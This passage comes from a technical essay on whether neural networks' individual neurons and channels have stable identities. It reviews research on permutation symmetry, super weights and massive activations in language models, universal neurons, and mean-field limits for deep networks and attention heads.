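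The explanation is that each wide network relies on a small share of its neurons. Suppose two networks each use 50 neurons in a layer of 1,000. By chance, only two or three positions will be active in both. Where one network has an active ReLU neuron and the other has weights near zero, averaging halves the active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so it contributes

½a · φ(½w·x) = ¼ a φ(w·x)

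The merged two-layer network therefore outputs about ¼(f_a + f_b). It contains both sets of neurons side by side and picks the same class as averaging the two networks' outputs would. The output shrinks further in deeper networks, so Ito and colleagues rescaled it before measuring the loss, using a fifth of the test images to choose the scale.

They tested this account by weakening weight decay, the penalty on large weights, from 0.003 to 0.0001. The weights then spread over more directions, and large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. So a low barrier between very wide networks is weak evidence that their neurons correspond, unless the same networks fail to merge without reordering.

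### Giving neurons fixed identities

Comparing neurons' responses to the same inputs is a more direct test. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* does this for networks in which the neurons are deliberately not interchangeable. Each layer uses the weights

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every run shares the same fixed F and D, and only W starts at random and changes in training. F adds a fixed random weight to each connection, and D can switch off training for some of them. Swapping two neurons' trained weights now changes the function, so the theorem about exchangeability no longer applies.

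The study trained pairs of such networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then searched for the reordering that made the paired neurons' responses most strongly correlated. When the fixed weights were large enough, the original order gave correlations almost as strong as the best reordering and far stronger than a random one. In these cases, the same neurons had similar features across separate runs throughout training.

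Masking some connections with F set to zero formally broke the symmetry, but the barrier between unaligned networks stayed high, and reordering the neurons reduced it about as well as in ordinary networks. A neuron with no connection to one pixel can often recover its value from correlated pixels nearby, so nearly any neuron can still learn nearly any feature.

Large fixed weights work by making some assignments cheaper than others. Each neuron starts from its own fixed direction and needs extra trained weight to reach a distant one, so swapping two neurons' features is costly if their fixed directions are far apart. For m neurons and data that vary in k directions, the gap between the two closest neurons scales as

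√k · m^(−2/k)

times the size of the fixed weights. With 64 neurons, this factor is about 0.02 for k = 2, 1.0 for k = 8 and 4.4 for k = 32. The experiments followed the same order. Merging two networks without reordering cost 46.4 percentage points of training accuracy for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32, although these averages come from only two pairs of networks each.

The features in these networks don't require particular neurons, but the architecture makes one neuron the easiest place for each. A statistical description could still work if it included a neuron's fixed weights among its parameters, and it would then predict which neurons each feature tends to occupy. The fixed weights give neurons stable labels, but when these weights dominate, the network stays close to the random features it began with. The study proves that a two-layer ReLU network in this state can't approximate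 certain targets well.

### Whether realistic layers are wide enough

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether practical networks already behave like very wide ones. They used a set of scaling rules that extends mean-field scaling to deep networks, and mostly avoided repeating training data. The width at which behaviour stopped changing much depended on the task:

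- about 128 for CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, over one full pass
- about 512 for ImageNet, over four passes with heavily varied images
- about 4,000 for language models trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, over one pass.

All three are within the range people use, and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Besides having similar losses, wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test examples, and their kernels and attention matrices (which record how strongly a language model's positions draw on one another) also converged. But kernels don't change when the responses rotate, so networks with matching kernels may still have different neurons.

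The distribution of single neurons' inputs is a better test, because mean-field theory predicts that it should be the same in every sufficiently wide network. In the last block of the networks trained on CIFAR-5m, this distribution started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, yet it was strikingly similar at different widths. In the language model it remained fairly close to Gaussian, with a different mean and spread. Comparing these histograms tests whether the networks share a distribution, but it doesn't test whether their neurons are independent and would miss a rare specialized neuron.

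On ImageNet and language, narrower networks fell behind wider ones as training went on, so the width needed to approximate the infinite-width limit grows with training time. Vyas and colleagues split the gap into variance, which disappears when one averages the outputs of many networks with different initial weights, and bias, which remains. In narrow networks the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones.

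That counts against the idea that a narrow layer is a smaller sample from the same distribution. The output of a two-layer network is an average over its neurons, so averaging 16 networks of 64 independently drawn neurons would give the same result as one network of 1,024. Averaging enough of them would remove the error completely. If a bias remained, the neurons in narrow two-layer networks would have to come from a different distribution. This inference is less secure for the deep networks in these experiments, because random errors in one layer pass through the next layer's nonlinearity and need not average to zero.

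When Vyas and colleagues instead trained for many passes on 200,000 of the CIFAR-5m images, performance on the training images kept depending on width even in the widest networks they tried. But on new images, both bias and variance still shrank towards zero as width increased.

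## Whether single neurons and axes matter in large language models

If the neurons of a wide layer were a large sample from one smooth distribution, removing any one of them should hardly change a language model's output. A neuron in one training run should also have no particular counterpart in another run, beyond the similar neurons that a large sample contains by chance. Researchers have tested both predictions on real models.

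Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is called a channel. The model's layers read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately, much like a two-layer network. An MLP's hidden neurons apply a nonlinearity, and a matrix called the down-projection writes their responses back to the stream. Some papers use "neuron" for residual channels as well as for hidden neurons, although the two are quite different.

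### Removing one weight out of billions

The best-known exceptions to the first prediction come from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that a handful of values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, they always occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, compared with a median size of 0.2. Their squares add up to 8.8 million, whereas if each of a token's 4,096 channels had a value of 1, the squares would add up to only 4,096.

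Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such values to single weights. The down-projection writes to channel j the sum

Σₖ Wⱼₖ hₖ

where hₖ is the response of hidden neuron k. In an early layer of Llama-7B, one term dominates this sum. Hidden neuron 7003 responds unusually strongly, and an unusually large weight connects it to channel 3968. Setting that weight to zero shrank the massive activation by 75%, and the model then wrote gibberish. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model put a probability of 81% on "cold". Without the weight, its top choice was "the", at 9%.

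Yu and colleagues list a super weight in LLaMA2-7B that writes to channel 2533 and one in LLaMA2-13B that writes to channel 4743. Sun and colleagues had already found massive activations in both channels. The combination of a strong response and a large outgoing weight resembles the ReLU outliers of van Meegen and Sompolinsky.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) later extended the tests to newer and larger models, searching 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set units to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. (A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts text as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) This took between 3 and 45 units. Most were outputs of the down-projection, so they were channels, not hidden neurons.

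Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of parallel MLPs called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed whole experts whose outputs create massive activations. The table compares the effects of targeted removals with controls from the same studies. Percentages are average accuracies on each study's own set of tests.

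| Model | Removed | Effect | Control | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4 massive activations | 69% → 37% | As many activations of median size | No drop |
| Llama-7B | 1 weight | 70% → 35% | The 7,000 largest other weights | 70% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 units | Perplexity 10 → 22,400 | Up to 1,000 random units | Modest rise in perplexity |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 experts | 70% → 55% | Random experts | No drop |
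| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 experts | 76% → 2% | Random experts | No drop |

In a homogeneous layer, the targeted removals and the controls would have similar effects. The control results are consistent with homogeneity, but the results of the targeted removals clearly aren't.

Weight size alone doesn't identify the critical units. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that removing the neurons with the largest weights harms a model but doesn't make it collapse completely, as removing its "keystone" neurons does. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose drastically in all five. Zeroing the two largest down-projection weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

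Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. I doubt their experiment can show this, because Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest weight. Three of the models that seemed robust were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qin and colleagues made the instruction-tuned versions of these models collapse by removing 4, 4 and 11 units respectively.

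There is better evidence for exceptions among mixture-of-experts models. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) used activation spikes, as Yu and colleagues had, to look for super weights in several of these models. Only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherently when he zeroed the candidate weights. Its super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

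### Small effects that do not add up

Qin and colleagues also removed every possible subset of the four critical units in two small models. The intact Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one unit raised it to between 18.1 and 18.5, and removing three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

The prediction that one unit hardly matters is literally true of this model. But in a homogeneous wide layer, small effects should also roughly add up. Removing the four units one at a time raises perplexity by a total of 1.6, so removing all four together should raise it to about 19.6. The actual result shows that these units compensate for one another's removal, and that no other units can compensate once all four are gone.

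An experimenter who deletes neurons one at a time could therefore miss the most important group in the network. But hidden neurons may also be less critical than the headline results suggest. When Qin and colleagues instead masked the top ten units in the matrices that feed the hidden neurons, perplexity in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 13.5 to 16.5. Masking 1,000 such units raised it to about 500.

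### Constants that carry no feature

Setting an activation to zero removes both its variation and its average, and removing the average can affect the model even if the activation never varies. Sun and colleagues separated the two effects by setting massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to their mean values instead of zero. Accuracy was 68.94%, compared with 68.95% for the intact model. These activations therefore carry almost no information about the particular text and act as constants that later layers depend on.

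The constants affect attention. An attention layer spreads a total weight of one over the available tokens, even when none of them is useful. Much of that weight goes to tokens with little content, such as the first one. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and massive activations make their tokens attract attention in this way. When Sun and colleagues added explicit, trainable constants to the attention layers, the massive activations did not form.

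*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that some forms of normalisation also eliminate massive activations but leave the attention sinks in place. It concludes that models use massive activations without strictly requiring them. A critical unit in a trained model may therefore be a by-product of design choices, and its importance is not evidence that it represents "French text" or any other feature.

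Chance largely determines which channels become massive. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The model has 1,024 channels, so two randomly chosen sets of three would share a channel less than 1% of the time. In the first run, the final three channels were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they stayed the largest.

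Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in the input to one MLP controls whether that MLP produces massive activations. The channel is fixed within each trained model, but its position differs between models, which makes this another case of symmetry breaking.

McClendon and colleagues also found regularities that need no labels. In a model with 51 million parameters, the peak size of the massive activation scaled approximately as

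λ^(−1/2)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. They explain this by a balance between growth and decay. A theory of this sort can predict how large an outlier will be without predicting which channel it will occupy. A statistical description that lists a few outliers separately from the bulk could accommodate all of these results, whereas one in which every unit contributes about 1/N could not. However, McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large channels survive to the end of training while similar ones shrink.

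### Neurons that recur in separate runs

Outlier channels have the same role in different runs, but that role is to act as a constant. To find features that recur, researchers compare how hidden neurons respond to text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and measured the correlation between every pair of neurons. They found that between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as a counterpart in another model.

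Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some switched off attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Others changed how certain the model's prediction was, or raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of next tokens.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the models' error.

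These neurons could recur even if they were independent draws from a distribution, because draws from a distribution with a narrow peak will land in that peak in many runs. How regularly they recur is more informative. Suppose a peak contains one neuron per network on average. With independent draws, all five networks would have at least one neuron there only 10% of the time. If all five almost always had one, training would have to be coordinating the neurons. A universal share of 1–5% is compatible with both independent draws and coordination.

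The neurons without a counterpart are equally ambiguous. They may be interchangeable samples from a broad distribution that has too many dimensions for samples to match closely, or each may combine several features in a way specific to one network.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters, from four families trained by different organisations. They matched two neurons if each was the other's most strongly correlated partner in the other model, and called these Rosetta neurons. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. But untrained networks produced few matches and showed no trend with size.

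In trained language models with 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a fiftyfold increase in total neurons would produce about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of the network would fall by a factor of about five.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective with scale, by rough measures, while other neurons did not. One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection of code, and the selection scored 0.98 out of a perfect 1. A neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection.

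### A statistical theory of identifiable neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a theory that never mentions a particular neuron. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature of rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. For each feature, s_r measures how strongly its best neuron responds to it relative to interference from other features. They then treat the network as the solution of

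maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns.

At the optimum, a little extra capacity must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. This makes r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) equal for all of those features, so

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Adding up s_r gives approximately r₀^β/(β − 1) when r₀ is large. Setting this equal to the budget κN shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to recur grows at the same rate, which is slower than N because β is greater than 1.

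An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The theory takes β as given, so it explains why the exponent is below one but doesn't predict its value. It also predicts that features already inside the cutoff become cleaner as N grows, which agrees with the rise in selectivity. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that deriving the allocation from training remains an open problem.

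Like the theory of Guo and colleagues, this one predicts how many features will stand out, but not which neuron will carry JavaScript.

### Axes that the architecture does not favour

Recurring hidden neurons are less surprising than massive channels, because an MLP applies its nonlinearity to each hidden neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which introduces a way to measure alignment with such axes, notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether neurons represent single concepts. It describes an emerging consensus that they have at least some tendency to do so.

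The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. Its channels should then be no more meaningful than any other directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why trained transformers depart from this prediction. It provisionally attributes the departure to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, and rules out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

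Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the gradient rotates the step. Adam divides each component of the gradient by that component's typical size. If the gradient stays at (3, 1), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). If rotating the gradient also rotated Adam's step, the second step would have been proportional to (0, 1.41).

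Swapping the two components of the gradient swaps the components of Adam's step, so Adam preserves the permutation symmetry even though it breaks the rotational symmetry. This fits the results from different seeds, in which a few channels always stand out but no channel is favoured in advance.

Later experiments support this account. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories developed outlier channels under Adam, but models trained with stochastic gradient descent had no privileged basis. McClendon and colleagues describe a much larger experiment in which Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam when training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and avoided the usual outliers.

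To study how training maintains large channels in Pythia, McClendon and colleagues also compared the rate at which the gradient would enlarge a channel's incoming weights with the rate at which weight decay shrinks them. The raw gradient would enlarge them at a rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. But Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size, and after this division the growth rate exceeded 0.01 for large channels and stayed near zero for random ones. A small but persistent gradient is enough to sustain a channel because Adam scales it up.

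A mean-field theory that assumes plain gradient descent would therefore miss these axes even if it described the architecture exactly, so the theory has to include the optimiser.

### Circuits made of neurons

Many interpretability researchers gave up on individual neurons because of superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. These directions are often easier to interpret than neurons, but training the dictionary takes a lot of compute and the reconstruction is imperfect.

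In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released in 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues from Transluce and Stanford found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these dictionaries. They traced which neurons affect an output and looked for small sets that account for it. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also repeated a case study from earlier work with learned features, using the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and obtained similar results. One hundred neurons is roughly 0.02% of that model's total of about 459,000 MLP neurons.

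*Literature Review*, a blog post about the paper, attributes the result to two choices. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons' activations instead of the MLP's outputs, and they used RelP, a more advanced method for attributing effects to neurons. The first choice matters because the down-projection that produces the outputs mixes the neurons into the residual stream, so a comparison that uses the outputs can make neurons look less useful than they are.

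The result makes neurons a practical unit for tracing causes, though it doesn't establish that each one has a single meaning. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulas, a test of subject-verb agreement with no formulas in it would make the neuron look specialised and the circuit look small. Superposition is compatible with sparse circuits as long as few features are active at once.

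How closely neurons match concepts also depends on training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also presented at ICML in 2026, describes models trained with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks often contained neurons and residual channels that corresponded to natural concepts, with connections that were easy to interpret. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability.

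## Whether a distribution over neurons can describe a circuit

The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced in a language model span many layers, whereas most mean-field results so far concern networks with a single hidden layer. In these two-layer networks, a neuron's incoming weights refer to inputs with fixed labels, so the weight on pixel 12 means the same thing for every neuron. In a deeper network, the incoming weights of a second-layer neuron refer to first-layer neurons, whose order is arbitrary, so a large weight on neuron 17 is uninformative until one knows what neuron 17 responds to.

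### The same neurons with different wiring

Suppose an input has four numbers, each 1 or 0, which record whether an image contains wheels, windows, feathers and a beak. Four first-layer neurons each copy a different one of these numbers. Two second-layer neurons each add the responses of two first-layer neurons, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, so each is active only when both of its parts are present. The output is the sum of the two second-layer responses.

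In network A, one second-layer neuron reads wheels and windows, and the other reads feathers and beak. In network B, one reads wheels and feathers, and the other reads windows and beak.

| The image contains | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels and windows | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers and a beak | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels and feathers | 0 | 1 |
| Windows and a beak | 0 | 1 |

Network A detects cars and birds, and network B detects neither, but each layer has the same distribution over neurons in both networks. In both networks, every first-layer neuron sends out one weight of 1 and one weight of 0, and every second-layer neuron receives two weights of 1 and two of 0. Recording where each weight leads would require labels for the neurons in the next layer, which a distribution doesn't have.

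*A mean-field limit for certain deep neural networks* (Araújo, Oliveira and Yukimura, 2019) uses a richer unit, the path, which is a chain of weights that runs from the input through one neuron in each layer to the output. But A and B also have the same eight paths. In both, each of the four parts has one path with a middle weight of 1 and one with a middle weight of 0. Detecting a car requires the wheels path and the windows path to meet at the same neuron, but a distribution over single paths doesn't record where paths meet.

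### Middle layers whose neurons become alike

In the limit that Araújo and colleagues study, this missing information makes no difference, because all the neurons in a middle layer compute the same thing. Fang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling from Features*, give a short calculation that explains why. If mean-field scaling applies at every layer, the input to neuron j in a middle layer is

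hⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ φ(h′ᵢ)

where h′ᵢ is the input to neuron i in the layer below. If the initial weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the N terms largely cancel and their sum has a typical size of √N. Dividing by N leaves 1/√N, which is about 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. As N grows, every neuron in the layer therefore starts with the same input, zero.

Training doesn't separate neurons that respond alike and receive the same error signal, because the change in a weight depends on the response of the neuron below and the error signal that reaches the neuron above. Fang and colleagues prove that, over a fixed number of training steps, the largest difference between any two neurons in a middle layer goes to zero as the width grows.

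The first hidden layer avoids the collapse because the number of inputs each of its neurons sums over doesn't grow with N. The last hidden layer avoids it because each neuron has its own outgoing weight, so the error signals differ. The collapse can therefore only happen in networks with at least three hidden layers (four layers of weights).

Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, find the same threshold. They report that in common architectures whose neurons all start with the same bias (a constant added to the input), training shifts every weight between two middle layers by the same amount. If each layer has 1,000 neurons, training effectively adjusts a single number shared by the million weights between them.

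Araújo and colleagues similarly find that, in their limit, the weights in the middle of a path through the network are independent of one another and of the weights at both ends, so they contain no information about a circuit. Their proof excludes the ReLU and keeps the first and last layers of weights fixed during training, though they think this second restriction is inessential.

This collapse is a property of the limit, not of deep networks in general. Practitioners usually make the initial weights larger, so that the sum over N neurons has a typical size of order 1 and the neurons start out different. In the formula above, this means giving the weights a variance of order N. μP, a scaling that Greg Yang and Edward Hu helped develop, also makes the neurons in the hidden layers start out different, and divides by the width only at the output.

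### Two ways to keep the wiring

Nguyen and Pham solve the labelling problem by giving neurons in the limit permanent labels. Each neuron in a layer has a label c, drawn from a probability distribution that doesn't change during training. The weight between two neurons is then a function of both their labels:

h(x, c) = ∫ w(c′, c) φ(h′(x, c′)) P(dc′)

Training changes the function w but not the labels. For a finite network, the labels can be the neurons' index numbers, and the formula then reproduces the network exactly. In the earlier example, w(windows, first neuron) is nonzero in network A and zero in network B.

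The labels only keep track of the neurons, so they don't break the permutation symmetry. Nguyen and Pham show that different labellings of the same random initialisation lead to weights with the same statistics. The important information is which labels are strongly connected to each other.

This framework can represent any circuit, but it doesn't necessarily simplify one. With two layers of 1,000 neurons, w can have a million different values, as many as the network has weights. w becomes a useful summary if the neurons fall into a few types. If network A has 250 copies of each first-layer neuron and 500 copies of each second-layer neuron, eight numbers describe all the connections between the layers, and a researcher can see from them that wheel neurons and window neurons excite car neurons.

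A circuit of this kind also persists in the infinite-width limit. Each path contributes only about a millionth of the output, but 125,000 of the million paths connect a wheel neuron to a car neuron, and that fraction stays the same as the layers widen. If a circuit ran through only one particular wheel neuron and one particular car neuron, its contribution would shrink to zero, as a single neuron's does in a two-layer network.

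Nguyen and Pham prove that wide networks follow the limit for a fixed training time, although the constants in their bound grow extremely fast with training time and depth. They also show that suitably correlated initial weights avoid the collapse. Under further conditions, neurons then stay varied throughout training, and a network of any depth reaches a global optimum if training converges. Their main results don't establish when training produces a few clean types. Networks A and B also show that knowing a layer is varied reveals little about its wiring, and different circuits may reach the same error.

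Fang and colleagues instead identify each neuron above the first layer by what it does. They list its inputs, before the nonlinearity, on every training example, and call this list the neuron's feature. The weight between two neurons is a function of their features. If the four images in the table are the training set, the second-layer neurons have the features

(1, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 0) in network A

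(0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1) in network B

so the two networks now have different distributions. This is closer to how interpretability researchers identify neurons, and it makes a neuron's meaning independent of its position in the layer below.

However, the description depends on the training set. Suppose wheels and windows always appear together in the training images. One neuron adds the wheels and windows responses and subtracts 1, while another doubles the wheels response and subtracts 1. Both have an input of 1 when the two parts are present and −1 when they are absent, so they have the same feature, and the theory has to assign them the same incoming weights. But a picture of a bicycle, which has wheels and no windows, would activate only the second neuron. Researchers often study circuits to predict behaviour on unusual inputs, where this difference matters.

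The lists are also long. With 50,000 training images, each neuron is a point in a 50,000-dimensional space. Nguyen and Pham note that with an infinite training set, which theorists often assume, each list would become a function over an infinite domain.

### Layers that interact only through kernels

Other theories of deep networks leave out which neurons connect to which so that their equations can be solved. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, argue that in wide layers the erratic behaviour of individual neurons averages out. Adjacent layers then influence each other only through two kernels per layer, one for the neurons' inputs and one for their responses.

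In this theory, the neurons in a layer are approximately independent Gaussian draws, and the input kernel sets their covariance across training examples. Training changes the kernels, so the network does learn features. With n training examples and N neurons, the size of the change is governed by a quantity proportional to

(training error) × n²/N

If the training error stays the same, doubling the number of examples has the same effect on this quantity as dividing the width by four. A layer can therefore be wide enough for its neurons to look Gaussian and still learn a lot.

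Seroussi and colleagues tested the theory on a student network with two hidden layers, using up to 1,024 examples. The target came from a teacher network with one neuron in each hidden layer, about the simplest circuit possible. As the problem grew, the student's first-layer weights became closer to Gaussian along their most variable direction. The student therefore learned the teacher's chain of two neurons without a matching chain of its own.

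The theory can distinguish networks A and B because their second layers respond to different images and so have different kernels. But independent Gaussian neurons have the same statistics after any rotation of the layer, so the theory can't assign the car response to a particular neuron or trace its connections. The Gaussian approximation also requires kernels with many strong directions, so it is less suitable for the networks in earlier experiments where a few neurons specialised.

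### Attention heads in wide limits

Attention heads are an especially clear example of how the choice of limit affects individual units. Each head in an attention layer computes two lists of s numbers for every token, a key and a query. The attention score sets how much one token draws on another. To compute it, the head multiplies each number in the first token's query by the matching number in the second token's key, adds the s products, and divides by a scaling factor. Either increasing s or adding more heads widens the layer.

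*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that if the size s of each head goes to infinity, all the heads in a layer come to behave identically, and the layer computes what a single head could compute. It also shows that if the number of heads goes to infinity while s stays fixed, the layer keeps a distribution of different heads throughout training.

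The collapse happens for a reason similar to the one in middle layers. Before training, keys and queries are unrelated, so the s products have random signs and their sum has a typical size of √s. Transformers usually divide this sum by √s, which leaves random scores of order 1 that differ between heads. μP divides by s instead, so the random scores shrink to about 1/√s, which is 0.125 for s = 64 and 0.016 for s = 4,096. Training adds a learned part that does not vanish when divided by s, but the heads no longer start out different, so they all learn the same thing.

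In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5m, the variance of the scores across heads fell roughly as 1/s² with the μP divisor, where s is the head size, so doubling the head size cut the variance to about a quarter. With the usual divisor, √s, the variance didn't fall, so heads of practical size can stay diverse. But Bordelon and colleagues prove that the √s version has no stable infinite-size limit under stochastic gradient descent. After two or more steps, the training signals diverge as s grows.

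When the number of heads grows instead, the heads play the role of neurons in a two-layer network. Each head responds to averages over all the heads, and different heads become independent. The numbers within one head don't, so the theory has to treat each head as a single unit with s interacting parts. For small heads, the distribution of scores isn't Gaussian even before training.

This limit preserves different kinds of head, but a finite layer may still lack the kind a circuit needs. Suppose the limiting distribution assigns a particular role to 1% of heads. A layer of 32 independently drawn heads would include at least one of them only 28% of the time. If a circuit needed one such head in each of two independent layers, about 8% of networks would have both. So a circuit that appears in nearly every training run must use more common kinds of head, or training must coordinate the heads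 in a way that independent draws don't capture.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on web text. They started with four layers of eight heads, each of size 8, and enlarged one dimension at a time. Adding heads improved the loss by a similar amount with either divisor. Making the heads larger helped much more with √s than with s, as one would expect if diverse heads are useful. The evidence is indirect, because a difference in loss doesn't show what the heads were doing. The models also used the Adam optimiser, while the exact theory covers only stochastic gradient descent.

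The kernels of the residual stream were nearly the same under both divisors, with a slight difference when the heads were large. A researcher who compared only these kernels could easily miss a difference in head diversity.

As the number of layers grows, theorists keep the residual stream stable by shrinking what each layer adds to it, and they must choose by how much. Dividing by the square root of the number of layers freezes the weights inside each attention layer and MLP in the infinite-depth limit, although the residual stream still changes through many tiny contributions. Dividing by the number of layers lets those weights keep changing during training, but the untrained network starts with less structure. Combining the square-root rule with infinitely large heads makes every attention score zero throughout training, so each head just averages over the tokens and no circuit can pick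 out a particular earlier word.

### Shallow mechanisms and coarser descriptions

Dmitry and Lauren say that mean-field theory extends to any number of layers but works best for shallow models, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. They expect it to be less useful for phenomena that depend strongly on depth. Two-layer networks, they say, have the advantage that the mean field isn't coupled across layers. They plan to study a multi-layer version of exclusive-or, a task whose answer depends on whether two inputs differ, as an example of mean-field theory describing a computation with several steps.

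The modular-addition network is shallow in this sense because it computes the answer with one hidden layer. The car detector needs two layers, and the specific connections between its neurons already matter. A deep model may contain many mechanisms this short, so the number of successive steps in a mechanism matters more than the number of layers in the model.

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to use statistical theory and interpretability together. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that predicts coarse aggregate statistics, including those of the hidden representations and final weights. They emphasise accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees, and they expect the theory to fail in many small or handcrafted examples. They hope it will put interpretability on firmer foundations. In that role, the theory wouldn't need to recover every connection in a circuit.

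*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, 2026) proposes a closer combination based on renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at successively coarser scales while keeping track of the details that still matter. An interpretability tool built this way would merge or discard fine details and also bound, or at least diagnose, the effect of ignoring them. For example, a small sparse autoencoder may find a single "scientist" feature, which a larger one splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Both descriptions may be useful, but a researcher needs to know when the coarser one is safe to use.

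Networks A and B show why such a tool would still need the wiring. Suppose we merge the wheels and windows neurons into a single variable equal to the sum of their responses, and do the same for feathers and beak. Network A's output depends only on these two sums, so the merge keeps everything needed to compute it. The same merge fails for network B, because an image with wheels and feathers and an image with wheels and a beak both give the sums 1 and 1, but the output is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Merging wheels with feathers, and windows with beak, would work for B but fail for A. A rule based only on the distribution of each layer's neurons could not choose the correct merge for both networks.

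Greenspan and colleagues raise the same difficulty in more general terms. Physicists usually merge parts of a system that are close together in space, but it is less clear what "close" means in a neural network. If a tool's notion of closeness doesn't match how the network's parts interact, merging them could produce a description that is harder to understand than the original. Their proposal is a research agenda, and one of its goals is to find the right notion of scale.
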